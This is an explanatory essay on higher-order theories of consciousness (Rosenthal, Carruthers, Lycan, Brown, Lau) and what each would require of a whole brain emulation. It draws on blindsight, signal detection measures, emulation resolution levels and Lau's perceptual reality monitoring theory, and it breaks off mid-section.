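# What higher-order theories of consciousness require of a brain emulation

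## The basic ideas of higher-order theories and brain emulation

According to higher-order theories of consciousness, a family of theories in philosophy and cognitive neuroscience, a mental state such as a pain or a visual experience is conscious when the person who has it also represents herself as having it. Many defenders of these theories think that the prefrontal cortex, the part of the brain behind the forehead, produces this representation. A brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces the internal workings of a brain as well as its outward behaviour. Nobody has yet emulated a human brain, but if someone did, a higher-order theorist would want to know whether the copy represents its own mental states as the original did. Understanding what an answer would involve requires a few ideas from the philosophy of mind, a few measures that psychologists use to study perception, and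 a sense of what emulators mean by a copy.

### First-order and higher-order states

The word "conscious" has several senses. A person is conscious when she is awake, and conscious of a car when she perceives it. Higher-order theories are mostly about a third sense, in which a particular mental state, such as a twinge or a glimpse of colour, is either conscious or not. The hardest property of such states to explain is phenomenal consciousness. A state is phenomenally conscious when there is something it is like for the subject to be in it. The phrase "something it is like" comes from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, writing in 1974.

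Suppose a woman looks at a red dot on a white screen. Her visual system goes into a state that represents the dot as red, small and slightly to the left. This is a first-order state, a mental state about the world or the body. She may also be in a state that represents that she is seeing a red dot. This is a higher-order state, a mental state about one of her other mental states. The first-order state is mistaken if the screen is blank, while the higher-order state is mistaken if she is not seeing a dot, so either can be mistaken without the other. Philosophers use the term metarepresentation for representing a representation, as the higher-order state does.

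### The transitivity principle and blindsight

Higher-order theorists start from the transitivity principle, on which a conscious state is one whose subject is aware of being in it. Weisberg and Rosenthal (2025), in *Higher-order theories of consciousness*, defend it by arguing that we would not call a pain conscious if the person in pain were wholly unaware of it. They treat the principle as common sense that identifies what a theory of consciousness has to explain, and they add two refinements. First, the awareness must seem direct to the subject, with no inference or testimony that she notices. If a trusted friend tells you that you are jealous, you become aware of your jealousy, but the jealousy may stay unconscious. Second, the awareness must present the state as the subject's own, since being aware of someone else's state, even directly, would not make that state conscious.

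Some philosophers doubt that the transitivity principle captures phenomenal consciousness. Daniel Stoljar argued in 2016 that talk of "what it is like" concerns how a state makes the subject feel, and that it doesn't follow that the subject is aware of the state. Weisberg and Rosenthal reply that unconscious anxiety can sour a person's mood and change her behaviour although there is nothing it is like for her to be in it. To exclude such cases, they say, Stoljar would have to add that the subject is aware of how she feels, which is the transitivity principle again. This reply works for readers who already think that unconscious anxiety has no feel, but it will not persuade those who think that a sour mood is what the anxiety feels like.

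Blindsight does the most to make the principle attractive. People with this condition have lost part of the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes, and they report seeing nothing in the matching part of the visual field. When experimenters press them to guess whether a grating there is horizontal or vertical, or whether a letter is an X or an O, they guess remarkably well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness* recounts from Lawrence Weiskrantz's studies that they can also reach for objects in the blind region with 80 per cent or more of normal accuracy. Something in these patients evidently represents the grating, but they seem to lack any awareness of seeing it. Higher-order theorists conclude that this awareness is what makes ordinary seeing conscious.

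Opponents who explain consciousness by first-order states alone interpret blindsight differently. Fred Dretske proposed that the patients have only unconscious belief-like states, too coarse to count as perceptions. Robert Kirk proposed that perceptions are conscious when they are available to belief and thought, and unconscious when they only guide movement. Others accept that blindsight perceptions are phenomenally conscious and say that the patients are unaware of their own experiences.

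Dretske's answer looks weakest against another patient, D.F., who has damage to both temporal lobes. She does no better than chance at saying how a slot is oriented, but she posts a letter through it almost normally, and her grip adjusts to the size of blocks she cannot tell apart. Control that fine is hard to attribute to a vague hunch. D.F. is not a problem for Kirk's answer, because her perceptions of shape guide her hand but never reach her judgements. Blindsight therefore gives a reason to take higher-order theories seriously, but it leaves open whether what is missing is awareness of the state or only its availability to thought.

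### Why the higher-order state need not be conscious

An old worry about the transitivity principle is that it leads to an infinite regress. The woman consciously sees the dot, so she must be in a second state that makes her aware of seeing it. If that second state also had to be conscious, she would need a third state to make her aware of the second, and so on in an infinite series of states, which no brain could hold.

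The reply is that the second state need not be conscious. The principle requires that the subject be aware of her seeing, and people are often aware of things through unconscious states. In subliminal priming, for example, a word flashed too fast for anyone to notice still affects how people respond to the next one, so their minds must have represented it. Weisberg and Rosenthal hold that the higher-order state is usually unconscious, and that the series ends with the second state. This also answers the complaint that the principle explains consciousness by consciousness, because the awareness it appeals to is a matter of representing something, which can happen unconsciously.

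If higher-order states are mostly unconscious, nobody can find them by introspection, and Weisberg and Rosenthal call them theoretical posits. The evidence for them has to come from behaviour and the brain, and the same would hold for an emulation.

### Three measures of perception

Because of cases such as blindsight, we need to distinguish how well a person detects a signal from what she says about it. Suppose an observer has to report, over several hundred trials, whether a faint red dot appeared. Her visual system is noisy, so the internal signal varies from trial to trial and is sometimes strong even when there was no dot.

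Her sensitivity, which psychologists write as d′ and pronounce "d-prime", is how well she can tell the signal from the noise. They measure it as the distance between the average signal with a dot and the average signal without one, in units of the noise's standard deviation, a measure of how much the noise varies. At a d′ of zero, the dot makes no difference to her. Her criterion is how strong a signal must be before she treats it as real. A cautious observer sets it high, so she misses many faint dots but rarely reports one that was absent. A bolder observer does the reverse, though the two may have the same d′. How often a person says "yes, I saw it" is therefore a poor measure of her eyesight on its own. Some theorists attribute blindsight to a criterion in the wrong place.

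The remaining measure, metacognitive efficiency, is how well a person's confidence tracks her correctness, relative to how well she does the task itself. It takes task performance into account because confidence tends to track correctness better when the task is easy. Suppose two observers are each right on three trials out of four. One is confident mostly when she is right, while the other is equally confident whether she is right or wrong. The second observer has lower metacognitive efficiency, though she sees the dots just as well.

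### Functionalism, emulation and simulation

Whether a computer could have higher-order states depends partly on whether functionalism is true. Functionalism is the view that a mental state is the state it is because of its causal role, meaning what causes it and what it causes. On this view, the mental state is the same whether nerve cells or silicon fill the role.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, higher-order theories explain phenomenal consciousness by what a mental state represents and its causal role in the mind. This approach fits well with functionalism, but the two positions are separate. Someone could accept a higher-order theory of human consciousness, reject functionalism, and deny that any program meets the theory's condition for consciousness.

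Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, an Oxford report that set the terms of the field, borrow their central distinction from computer science. A simulation reproduces the outward results of a system. An emulation reproduces the internal causal dynamics that lead to those results, at some suitable level of description. They also state the difference formally. Let the original have a state x, which changes by a rule f under inputs I and yields outputs O by a rule g:

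x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

The copy has a state X and rules F and G. It simulates the original if, from nearly the same starting state and with the same inputs, its states stay close to the original's and its outputs match within a tolerance. It is an emulation if, in addition, F is the same rule as the original's f once each state of the copy is matched with a state of the original. Without that last condition, a well-chosen G could produce the right outputs from quite different inner workings. Even three neurons can behave chaotically, so no copy would match a brain step for step forever. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore loosen the definition to allow errors smaller than the brain's own noise.

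*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may write just as the diarist does, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely invent one, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there is none. Similarly, a simulation could print "I see a red dot" without any inner state that corresponds to the woman's representing herself as seeing one. On a higher-order theory, whether the simulation consciously sees the dot depends on whether it has that inner state.

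Sandberg and Bostrom list "mind emulation", a copy with the same subjective states as the original, among their criteria of success. They set this criterion aside after noting that it assumes different physical systems can have the same mental states. Zanichelli and colleagues leave consciousness out of their survey.

### The eleven resolutions

Much depends on which level of description counts as "suitable". Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels, from the coarsest resolution to the finest, in a scale adapted from John Fiala, a participant in the workshop behind their report.

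| Level | Name | What the model contains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Computational module | Abstract information processing, as in classic AI |
| 2 | Brain region connectivity | Whole regions and the links between them |
| 3 | Analog network population model | Groups of neurons, with activity averaged over time |
| 4 | Spiking neural network | Firing of neurons and changing states of synapses |
| 5 | Electrophysiology | Ion channels, currents and voltages |
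| 6 | Metabolome | Concentrations of metabolites and neurotransmitters |
| 7 | Proteome | Concentrations of proteins, levels of gene expression |
| 8 | States of protein complexes | How proteins fit together |
| 9 | Distribution of complexes | Where in the cell the complexes sit |
| 10 | Stochastic behaviour of single molecules | Positions of individual molecules |
| 11 | Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules |

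Many so-called digital twins of the brain belong roughly at Level 2. *近七千个“数字孪生脑”成功构建* (张, 2026), a Chinese newspaper article, reports that an international team fitted models of 90 connected regions, with no individual neurons, to the brain scans of 6,986 people. The team tuned each model until its simulated scanner signal resembled the person's own at rest.

Level 4 models individual neurons. Each is usually a unit that adds up its inputs until they cross a threshold, fires, and resets, with no shape or chemistry. Level 5 divides each neuron into compartments and tracks the currents through its membrane, and level 6 adds the chemicals that surround and nourish it. A model can also combine levels of detail. For example, the Allen Institute for Brain Science's model of mouse visual cortex, described by Zanichelli and colleagues, has about 52,000 finely detailed neurons surrounded by 179,000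 simple ones.

Emulating a brain is feasible only if the brain has what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, meaning a level below which fine detail makes no difference to what happens above it. Computers have it, since one can copy a program's logic without modelling the electrons. Nobody knows whether brains have such a level, or where it would be. An informal poll at the 2007 workshop favoured levels 4 to 6, though two participants were hopeful about coarser models and two suspected that the finer levels 8 or 9 might be necessary at first. The poll was about whole brains, and the workshop deliberately avoided the theory of mind, so the result is weak evidence about how much detail is needed to copy metarepresentation in particular.

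### Where brain emulation stands

Brain emulation has advanced furthest in small animals. Biologists have mapped all the synapses of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, and models of the worm in a virtual body reproduce some of its crawling. They also have complete wiring diagrams of the adult fruit fly, whose brain has roughly 140,000 neurons, and there are basic models of the larval zebrafish. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues turned a fly diagram into a spiking model that responded to simulated sugar much as real flies do. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, explains that the model is simple. Every neuron has the same settings, and the strength of each connection is its synapse count times a single constant. He concludes that nobody has uploaded a fly. The company Eon Systems says that it has joined a complete fly emulation to a simulated body, but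 when The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* appeared, it had released only the brain model, which is based on Shiu's, and not the link to the body. The recordings needed to check such models are also incomplete. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, nobody has recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once with single-neuron resolution, and recordings of the worm cover about half.

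Emulating a mammal's brain is much further off. The mouse brain has some 70 million neurons, and the largest detailed model described in SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It's Wildly Realistic* covers nearly ten million, all in the cortex. The human brain has 86 billion. Researchers have imaged about one cubic millimetre of it at the resolution of synapses, or 0.00007 per cent, and in the original release had checked 104 of the sample's roughly 16,000 cells by hand. A team at Fudan University ran a model with the full 86 billion neurons in 2024. According to Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, it ran at 1/120th of natural speed for five minutes of brain time, with wiring extrapolated from an MRI scan, so it showed that computers can run a model of that size but little about any person's brain. Measuring the brain is now a bigger obstacle than computing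 power. The University of Warwick's *How close are we to building a digital copy of the human brain?*, which covers a 2026 review of the field, reports that a synapse-level map of a human brain is far beyond present technical and economic means. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a project that will spend five years collecting data, amid doubts about its feasibility. According to the Asimov Press essay, new methods of enlarging and colour-coding tissue could cut the cost of mapping a mouse brain from billions of dollars to about $100 million. The essay forecasts that a running human emulation is "likely in the next few decades", but this is one informed writer's guess and assumes that methods still unproven on a whole mouse brain will scale to a human one.

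## Which higher-order theory is being applied, and what it requires

Anyone judging an emulation by a higher-order theory would first have to choose a version of the theory, because the same emulation could pass on one version and fail on another. On every version, a sensory state is not enough by itself to produce experience. The versions differ on whether a first-order state has to exist, and on whether the higher-order state has to occur or only be available. They also differ on whether the higher-order state needs concepts such as "seeing", and whether it carries the content of the experience, which for the woman looking at the dot is the dot's redness, size and position.

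### Rosenthal's higher-order thoughts

In David Rosenthal's version, the higher-order state is a thought. The woman consciously sees the dot when she has a thought that she is seeing red. The thought must actually occur and must seem direct to her, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rosenthal allows her to reach it by unconscious inference. For example, if a man unconsciously registers the spring in his step and the smile on his face, and so comes to think that he is cheerful, his cheerfulness is conscious.

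Rosenthal models our awareness of our own mental states on thought rather than perception, partly because perceiving involves sensory qualities. Weisberg and Rosenthal argue that seeing comes with colours and smelling with odours, but that we have no good reason to think our awareness of our own states adds further qualities. To be aware of seeing red through a thought, the thinker needs concepts, at least of seeing and of red. Critics doubt that thoughts could capture what people experience, because people can tell apart far more shades than they have names for. Weisberg and Rosenthal answer that comparative concepts such as "lighter than" would cover a vast range of shades. An emulation would need these concepts too, and would have to apply them to its own states automatically.

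On Rosenthal's view, not every record of a mental state would make that state conscious. In 1993 Alvin Goldman asked why, if awareness makes a mental state conscious, awareness of a rock does not make the rock conscious. Weisberg and Rosenthal reply that the thought has to attribute a state to the thinker herself, and it is unclear what being in a "rock state" would mean. She could attribute a liver state to herself, but they add that liver states, unlike sensations, probably cannot trigger such thoughts spontaneously. Whoever ran an emulation would probably have software that recorded which simulated neurons were active. Those records would be about the emulated woman's sensory states, but they would not be her thoughts about herself, so on this view they would not make her seeing conscious.

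### Availability and inner sense

Peter Carruthers thought that Rosenthal's version required too much of the brain. Someone looking at a city from a tower seems to see trees, roads, cars and pedestrians all at once. On Rosenthal's version, she would need either a separate thought for each of them or a few immensely complex thoughts. Carruthers proposed that a perception is conscious when it is available to cause a higher-order thought, whether or not it causes one. Weisberg and Rosenthal respond that people take in much less detail than they suppose. For example, they may be aware of a dense grove at the edge of vision without representing the shapes and colours of the trees.

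Carruthers had to explain how a thought that never occurs could give a perception its feel. He relied on the view that what a state represents depends partly on how other systems in the mind use it. The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates this with a device that turns a video camera's output into patterns of touch on a blind person's back or tongue. Users at first feel only tickling, but once they control the camera they come to perceive objects moving in space, although the device works just as before. Carruthers thought that a perception of green similarly comes to represent that something seems green because a theory-of-mind system, which attributes mental states, is ready to treat the perception as an experience.

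Weisberg and Rosenthal object that a disposition to be aware of something is not awareness of it. A person absorbed in a film could notice the feeling in her left foot at any moment, but that does not mean she is already conscious of it. One possible reply uses Daniel Dennett's example that people know wild zebras do not wear overcoats, even if they have never considered the matter. The reply works for knowledge, which people keep even while they sleep, but it is less convincing for feelings.

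The disagreement would matter if an emulation's makers, to save computing power, ran the theory-of-mind system only when another process called on it. On Rosenthal's view, the emulation would then lose most of its experiences, because the higher-order thoughts would not occur. On Carruthers's view, it might keep them if the system counted as available while idle.

David Armstrong and William Lycan modelled the higher-order state on perception instead. On their inner-sense theory, the brain scans its own sensory states much as the eyes scan the surroundings, and produces a second representation that is as fine-grained as the first and needs no concepts. Carruthers objected that such a scanner would have to detect physical events in the brain and reconstruct the experiences from them. He argued that this would make it almost as complex as the visual system, and that nobody has a plausible account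 of why it would have evolved. If the scanner responds to the physical form of sensory states, an emulation that implements the sensory cortex in a more efficient form would also need a modified scanner.

Brown, Lau and LeDoux report in *Understanding the Higher-Order Approach to Consciousness* that inner-sense theories have lost support because nobody has found the scanner in the brain. Lycan gave up his theory mainly because he came to think that attention to a first-order state is enough to make it conscious, and that attention need not represent the state. Carruthers also abandoned his and now explains consciousness in first-order terms, though he still prefers his old view to Rosenthal's. Their changes of mind are a reason to give both theories less weight when judging an emulation, though they don't refute either one.

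### One state or two

Rosenthal holds that the sensory state and the thought about it are separate. Uriah Kriegel and Rocco Gennaro hold that the sensory representation and the awareness of it are parts of one complex state, and that the whole is conscious. Philosophers usually call such views self-representational. Kriegel adds that a real psychological process must integrate the parts, so that the whole has effects that the parts would lack if they merely occurred together. Weisberg and Rosenthal object that neither philosopher has adequately described what holds the parts together. Without that description, someone building a brain emulation could not check whether it integrates the parts in the required way.

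Richard Brown, by contrast, identifies the experience with the higher-order state alone. On this view, which he calls HOROR ("higher-order representation of a representation"), there is something it is like to represent oneself as seeing red, but never anything it is like to be in the first-order state. Brown and colleagues say that this representation involves concepts, but leave it unclear whether it has to be a thought.

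*The Emperor's New Phenomenology?*, by Lau and Brown, also describes a compromise called the joint-determination view, without firmly endorsing it. On this view, the higher-order state represents something like "I am vividly perceiving whatever state F represents", where F is a first-order state. The higher-order state supplies the vividness, and F supplies the colour and shape. The higher-order state works as a pointer, a symbol that refers to where information is held without copying it. Lau's perceptual reality monitoring theory also uses higher-order states that only point to sensory ones.

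| Version | Must a first-order state exist? | Must the higher-order state occur? | Does it need concepts? | Does it carry the content? | What an emulation must reproduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher-order thought (Rosenthal) | No, though one normally causes the thought | Yes | Yes | Yes | Automatic thoughts about its own states, and the concepts they use |
| Dispositional (Carruthers) | Yes | No, it need only be available | Yes, in the system that would form the thought | No, the sensory state carries it | Detailed sensory states within reach of a working theory-of-mind system |
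| Inner sense (Armstrong, Lycan) | No, according to Lycan | Yes | No | Yes, in fine detail | A scanner almost as complex as the senses it scans |
| Self-representational (Kriegel, Gennaro) | Yes, as part of the conscious state | Yes, as another part | Yes, in most versions | Partly, alongside the sensory part | Both parts and whatever unites them |
| HOROR (Brown) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, and it is the experience | Higher-order representations of the right kind |
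| Joint determination (Lau and Brown) | Only for specific content | Yes | Unsettled | Only the vividness | Both states, and a working reference from one to the other |

### When the higher-order state is wrong

Suppose the dot is green and the woman's sensory state represents green, but her higher-order state represents her as seeing red. On Rosenthal's view, what it is like for her is what it is like to see red, because how her mental life seems to her depends on how she represents it. On Carruthers's view, the mismatch cannot arise, because the same sensory state carries both contents. It cannot arise on the joint-determination view either, because the higher-order state does not specify a colour of its own.

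Inner-sense theorists have more trouble with mismatches between a sensation and its higher-order representation. Scott Sturgeon argued that someone whose inner sense malfunctioned in this way would sincerely judge both "it's green" and "it seems red" at the same time. Nobody appears to be in this position. Self-representational theories also face the problem. Vincent Picciuto pointed out that a sensation of green could combine with the judgement "I am experiencing yellow" in Kriegel's complex state. He proposed instead that the higher-order part quotes the sensation, as a sentence can quote a word, so the two cannot conflict.

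Now suppose that the woman has no visual state at all but still thinks she is seeing red. Her thought is an empty higher-order state, meaning that its supposed first-order target does not exist. Rosenthal says that her experience is again like seeing red, and he doubts that anyone can draw a principled line between this case and the previous one. *Is Higher-Order Misrepresentation Empirically Plausible?* (Kirkeby-Hinrup, 2022) quotes his reasoning. If a person is aware of a red state but has only a green one, we could equally well say that her thought misdescribes the green state or that it is about a red state that does not occur. A theorist who allows large errors of colour would therefore find it hard to exclude the empty case.

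### Block's argument and the replies

Ned Block, a philosopher at New York University, used the empty case to argue against higher-order theories as a whole. He distinguishes ambitious higher-order theories from modest ones. An ambitious theory aims to explain phenomenal consciousness, while a modest theory explains only a different kind of consciousness, according to *The Consciousness Paradox*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of Gennaro's book of that name. The blog post *Phenomenally HOT* adds that a modest theorist can agree with Block that some sensations are phenomenally conscious though their subject is not aware of them. His argument would not apply to a modest theory, but such a theory would not help decide whether there is anything it is like to be an emulation.

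In *The Higher Order Approach to Consciousness Is Defunct* (2011), Block argues that ambitious theories contradict themselves. According to such a theory, what it is like for the woman with the empty thought is the same as for someone who really sees red, so she must be in some conscious state. That state cannot be the visual state of red, because she has no such state. By the transitivity principle, it cannot be the thought either, because she is not aware of having that thought. So the theory implies both that she is in a conscious state and that she is not. Block also finds it mysterious that merely thinking one is in pain should be as awful as pain.

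Rosenthal replies that a state can be conscious without existing. Lau and Brown compare this to my falsely believing that you wrote a letter complaining about a university policy. The letter does not exist, but I can still say what it complains about. Similarly, the woman's thought describes her as being in a red visual state, and Rosenthal means no more than this when he calls the missing state conscious. Weisberg (2011) accepts Block's charge that he abused the notion of "what it is like", but defends his use of it. Jacob Berger goes further and treats consciousness primarily as a property of people, based on how their mental lives appear to them, rather than as a property of states.

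Weisberg and Rosenthal also argue that higher-order thoughts are never really empty. Each one is about the thinker, who exists, and she will always be in some state that the thought can be said to misdescribe. This is harder to accept. If the woman is hearing a bell and seeing nothing, it seems arbitrary to say that she misrepresents her hearing as seeing red. The reply about non-existent states does not need such a target, and it does remove the contradiction, but it uses "conscious state" oddly, since someone who searched the emulation for its conscious state would find only the thought.

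Brown avoids the oddity of a non-existent state being conscious by saying that the higher-order representation, whether or not it is a thought, has the phenomenal consciousness. Weisberg and Rosenthal object that on Brown's view there is nothing it is like to be in pain, only something it is like to represent oneself as being in pain, and they regard conscious pain as a paradigm of phenomenal consciousness. They add that the disagreement may turn out to be about words. The dispute makes little difference to what an emulation must contain, since on both views the higher-order state is enough for experience.

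Other higher-order theorists accept that thoughts can be empty but deny that experience results. Gennaro argues that the theory is meant to explain what makes a first-order state conscious, so there must be one. Jonathan Wilberg takes a similar position. Kirkeby-Hinrup calls this the "no-consciousness reply" and argues against it by pointing to how brains fail. Information can be corrupted as it passes between or within the brain's systems, or a system can process intact information wrongly. Such faults often change experience without abolishing it. He thinks it would be ad hoc to claim that the processes behind consciousness can only be destroyed and never corrupted.

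Both kinds of corruption could occur in many ways in an emulation, since its makers could make mistakes in the connections between regions or in the workings of a region. But Kirkeby-Hinrup's examples do not fully support his argument. When carbon monoxide poisoning leaves someone unable to recognise objects, her higher-order states may represent her damaged vision accurately. Her altered experience would then show that first-order states can be corrupted, which Gennaro could accept, but not that she is ever wrong about them.

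### Evidence from patients and experiments

Whether empty higher-order states ever occur is partly an empirical question. Lau and Brown assume that first-order states occur in early sensory areas and higher-order states in the prefrontal cortex and perhaps parietal areas. They look for people whose experience exceeds what their sensory areas could support.

Lau and Brown's most dramatic case is a rare form of Charles Bonnet syndrome. People with the syndrome vividly hallucinate faces, familiar people and geometric designs, but are otherwise lucid and often accept that a visual deficit causes the hallucinations. In the rare form, the damage includes the primary visual cortex. Block has favoured the idea that conscious vision depends on signals returning to that area from later visual areas. If he is right, these patients have visual experiences without the first-order states that should produce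 them. However, none of them had lost the whole visual cortex, and a first-order theorist can say that the surviving areas represent the faces. Lau and Brown think later visual areas are a better location for first-order states. The cases are therefore stronger evidence against one view of where those states are than against first-order theories in general. Kirkeby-Hinrup defends the possibility of misrepresentation, but argued in 2014 that these patients are not evidence of it.

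Lau and Brown's laboratory evidence concerns attention. In 2011 Rahnev, Maniscalco and colleagues showed observers striped patterns in attended and unattended parts of the visual field. They gave the unattended patterns a stronger contrast, so that d′ was the same in both places. The observers still reported seeing a pattern more often in the unattended places, whether or not one was there. When they judged which way the stripes tilted, they rated the unattended patterns as more visible but were no more accurate about them. In a brain-imaging study the following year, observers were more confident when activity in attention-related areas was low, although they were no more accurate and the average activity in their early visual areas was no different.

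The researchers explain these results by proposing that attention makes the internal signal less variable, and that observers apply a single criterion to the whole visual field. Suppose, for example, that the signal's standard deviation is 1 with attention and 2 without it. A pattern raises the average signal from 0 to 1 with attention and from 0 to 2 without, so d′ is 1 in both cases. If the criterion is also 1, observers will say "yes" with attention on 50 per cent of trials with a pattern and 16 per cent of trials without one. Without attention, these figures rise to 69 and 31 per cent, because the noisier signal crosses the criterion more often.

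Lau and Brown count the setting of this criterion as a higher-order process because it takes account of how first-order signals vary. The effect persisted when the experimenters told observers after each trial whether they had been right, so the observers probably weren't using a deliberate strategy of answering "yes" more readily without seeing anything extra, though an automatic bias in reporting remains possible. The experiments suggest that experience can be more vivid than the sensory signal warrants, but since the observers did have first-order states, they don't suggest that experience can occur without such a signal. Lau and Brown draw a similar lesson from the edge of the visual field, which seems colourful although the eye supplies little detail there, but they concede that this example rests on introspection.

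Older examples concern pain. Rosenthal describes dental patients who feel pain during drilling although the relevant nerves are dead, apparently because fear, noise and vibration lead them to think they are in pain. After hearing this explanation, they feel only the vibration. Lycan suggested that patients on morphine, who say that their pain feels the same but no longer bothers them, may also lack a first-order pain. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that the dental patients may have vividly imagined pain, or that their expectation may have caused a real first-order pain.

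Weisberg and Rosenthal put more weight on change blindness, in which people fail to notice a conspicuous change in something they are looking at. They may be aware of seeing the object as it was, while their visual system registers how it is now. This is good evidence of misrepresentation only if the visual system has kept no representation of the old appearance. Otherwise, the higher-order state may correctly represent an outdated first-order state.

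Block's own evidence concerns the reverse situation, in which people seem to experience more than they can report. In 1960, George Sperling briefly showed people twelve letters. They had the impression of seeing all of them clearly but could name only about four. But they could name any four if a cue told them which ones immediately after the letters disappeared. Block concludes that they consciously saw all twelve, and that experience overflows the limited system that reports on it, which he places in the prefrontal cortex. The experiment is also compatible with Lau and Brown's reply that one higher-order state could represent a person as clearly seeing twelve letters without specifying which letters, while the details remained in an unconscious memory.

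### Whether experience could survive without the sensory cortex

Suppose emulators copied the woman's higher-order system perfectly, left out her visual cortex, and artificially supplied the signals that normally lead her to think she is seeing red. On Rosenthal's and Brown's versions, her experience would be just like seeing a red dot, even though nothing in the emulation represented the dot. Lycan's theory implies the same if the emulators copied the inner scanner and drove it in this way. On Carruthers's version, she would have no visual experience, because there would be no sensory state for a thought to be about. On Kriegel's and Gennaro's versions, she would also have none, because the state would lack one of its parts. On the joint-determination view, she would have the sense of vividly seeing something, but it would have no colour or shape, and she could not say what it was.

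These conclusions depend on where the brain represents the details of experience. Rosenthal's theory does not specify which regions produce higher-order thoughts, and Gennaro places many of them outside the prefrontal cortex. Lau and Brown consider it an open question whether prefrontal representations are detailed enough to account for the richness of ordinary vision. If they are not, an emulation without a visual cortex might have at most sparse experiences, even if a higher-order state is enough for experience.

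An emulation might also be more prone to empty states than a brain is. Weisberg and Rosenthal mention, as one possible answer to the misrepresentation problem, that a higher-order state may fail to form without suitable feedback from the sensory state it is about. If living brains have this safeguard, empty states may never occur in them. An emulation that drove the higher-order system directly, or left out the feedback connections, would lack the safeguard and could produce the states that Block and Rosenthal argued about.

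## How a perceptual reality monitor works

On the joint-determination view, a higher-order state marks a sensory state as vivid perception, but the view leaves open how the brain determines which states get this mark. The cognitive neuroscientist Hakwan Lau proposed a mechanism in his 2022 book *In Consciousness We Trust*. According to his perceptual reality monitoring theory, part of the brain automatically checks whether a sensory signal reflects the world at that moment, and what the person experiences depends on the result. Because this check is a computation with inputs and outputs, the theory comes closer than most of its rivals to a specification that an emulation's builders could follow.

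### Why sensory signals need checking

Neurons that represent something often fire when it is absent. Matthias Michel gives several examples in *The perceptual reality monitoring theory*. Neurons that respond to faces sometimes fire spontaneously as fast as they do when a face appears. If someone memorises five objects and then waits ten seconds with nothing to look at, researchers can often tell from the activity in her visual areas what she is remembering. Expecting a stimulus can also activate its representation before the stimulus appears.

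In all these cases, the person would be wrong to believe what the signal indicates. For example, a woman who is remembering a red dot should not point to it on the screen. Michel argues that similar signals must therefore affect belief and action differently depending on their source, and that the brain needs a mechanism between perception and the rest of cognition to do this. This mechanism is the reality monitor, which he and Lau also call the discriminator.

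The name "discriminator" comes from generative adversarial networks, a kind of machine-learning system in which two programs train against each other. The generator produces, for example, pictures of faces, and the discriminator tries to tell them from real photographs. As one improves, the other has to improve too. In the theory, the sensory systems are the generators, since they can produce activity with or without a stimulus. The comparison only goes so far, because an engineer tells the discriminator during training which pictures were photographs, and nobody labels the brain's signals in this way. The monitor would have to learn from something else, perhaps from whether the person can also touch what she seems to see. Phillips and Brown, in *In Consciousness We Trust*, a review with the same title as the book, complain that Lau says little about the monitor's computations beyond this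 comparison. (Simon Brown, the reviewer, is not the Richard Brown who holds the HOROR view.)

Michel's argument makes it plausible that brains sort their sensory signals, but it is less clear that a single mechanism does the sorting, or that the sorting makes anything conscious. Phillips and Brown point out that animals without a prefrontal cortex presumably have as much noise in their sensory areas as people do, yet they cope with it. If these animals filter the noise in some other way, Lau has to explain whether that filter also produces experience, and why humans use a different one.

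### The cues the monitor uses

According to Michel, the most important cue is probably the signal-to-noise ratio, meaning how far current sensory activity exceeds the usual level of noise. Absolute activity would be a poor guide because it depends on the state of the sensory system as well as on the stimulus. To use the ratio, the monitor needs an estimate of the noise. Michel thinks the brain probably could not measure the noise in every group of neurons from moment to moment, and that the monitor more plausibly relies on standing assumptions about it. These assumptions can be wrong, and the theory uses such errors to explain several odd effects in perception.

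The monitor may also use the person's control over a signal. If the woman can turn the red dot green by deciding to, she is probably imagining it. Control isn't enough on its own, because she can also change what she really sees by moving her eyes. Predictability is another cue, because signals that the brain produces involuntarily tend to be less predictable than signals from outside. A dot that flickers for no reason is therefore more likely to be noise. Some signals never reach the monitor, because they are too weak or too brief, or because no pathway connects them to it. For example, the monitor gets no direct input from the retina.

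If the monitor relies on such cues, misleading cues should cause it to make errors. Real objects rarely follow a person's eye movements exactly. Researchers have produced images that do, for example by mounting a tiny projector on a contact lens, and in most cases the image soon disappears from view. Michel argues that this happens because the monitor classifies the image as unlikely to come from outside. Visual neurons also respond less to a constant input over time, but he cites a 2015 review by Rozhkova and Nikolaev, which concluded that such adaptation cannot explain all the evidence.

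Something similar may happen in motion-induced blindness, in which a bright yellow disc vanishes while a grid of blue crosses rotates behind it. New and Scholl proposed that the disc resembles a scotoma, a blind spot caused by damage to the retina, because it stays still while everything around it moves. A visual system that has learned to ignore scotomas would ignore the disc too. Both effects suggest that the brain discards strong signals that look like artefacts. They are weaker evidence for Lau's theory, because the visual system could discard these signals without a separate monitor.

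### From a sensory signal to a stubborn belief

The monitor's output has two parts, a pointer and a verdict on how reliable the signal is. Michel explains the pointer by comparing it to computer memory. If a computer stores today's date at address 100, a pointer to address 100 refers to the date without containing it. A program that needs the date can "dereference" the pointer, which means looking up what address 100 holds. Suppose activity at address 101 in the woman's visual system represents a red dot. The monitor's output would mean something like "101 reflects the world as it is right now". The dot's color, shape and position are represented only in the sensory state, where other systems look them up when they need them.

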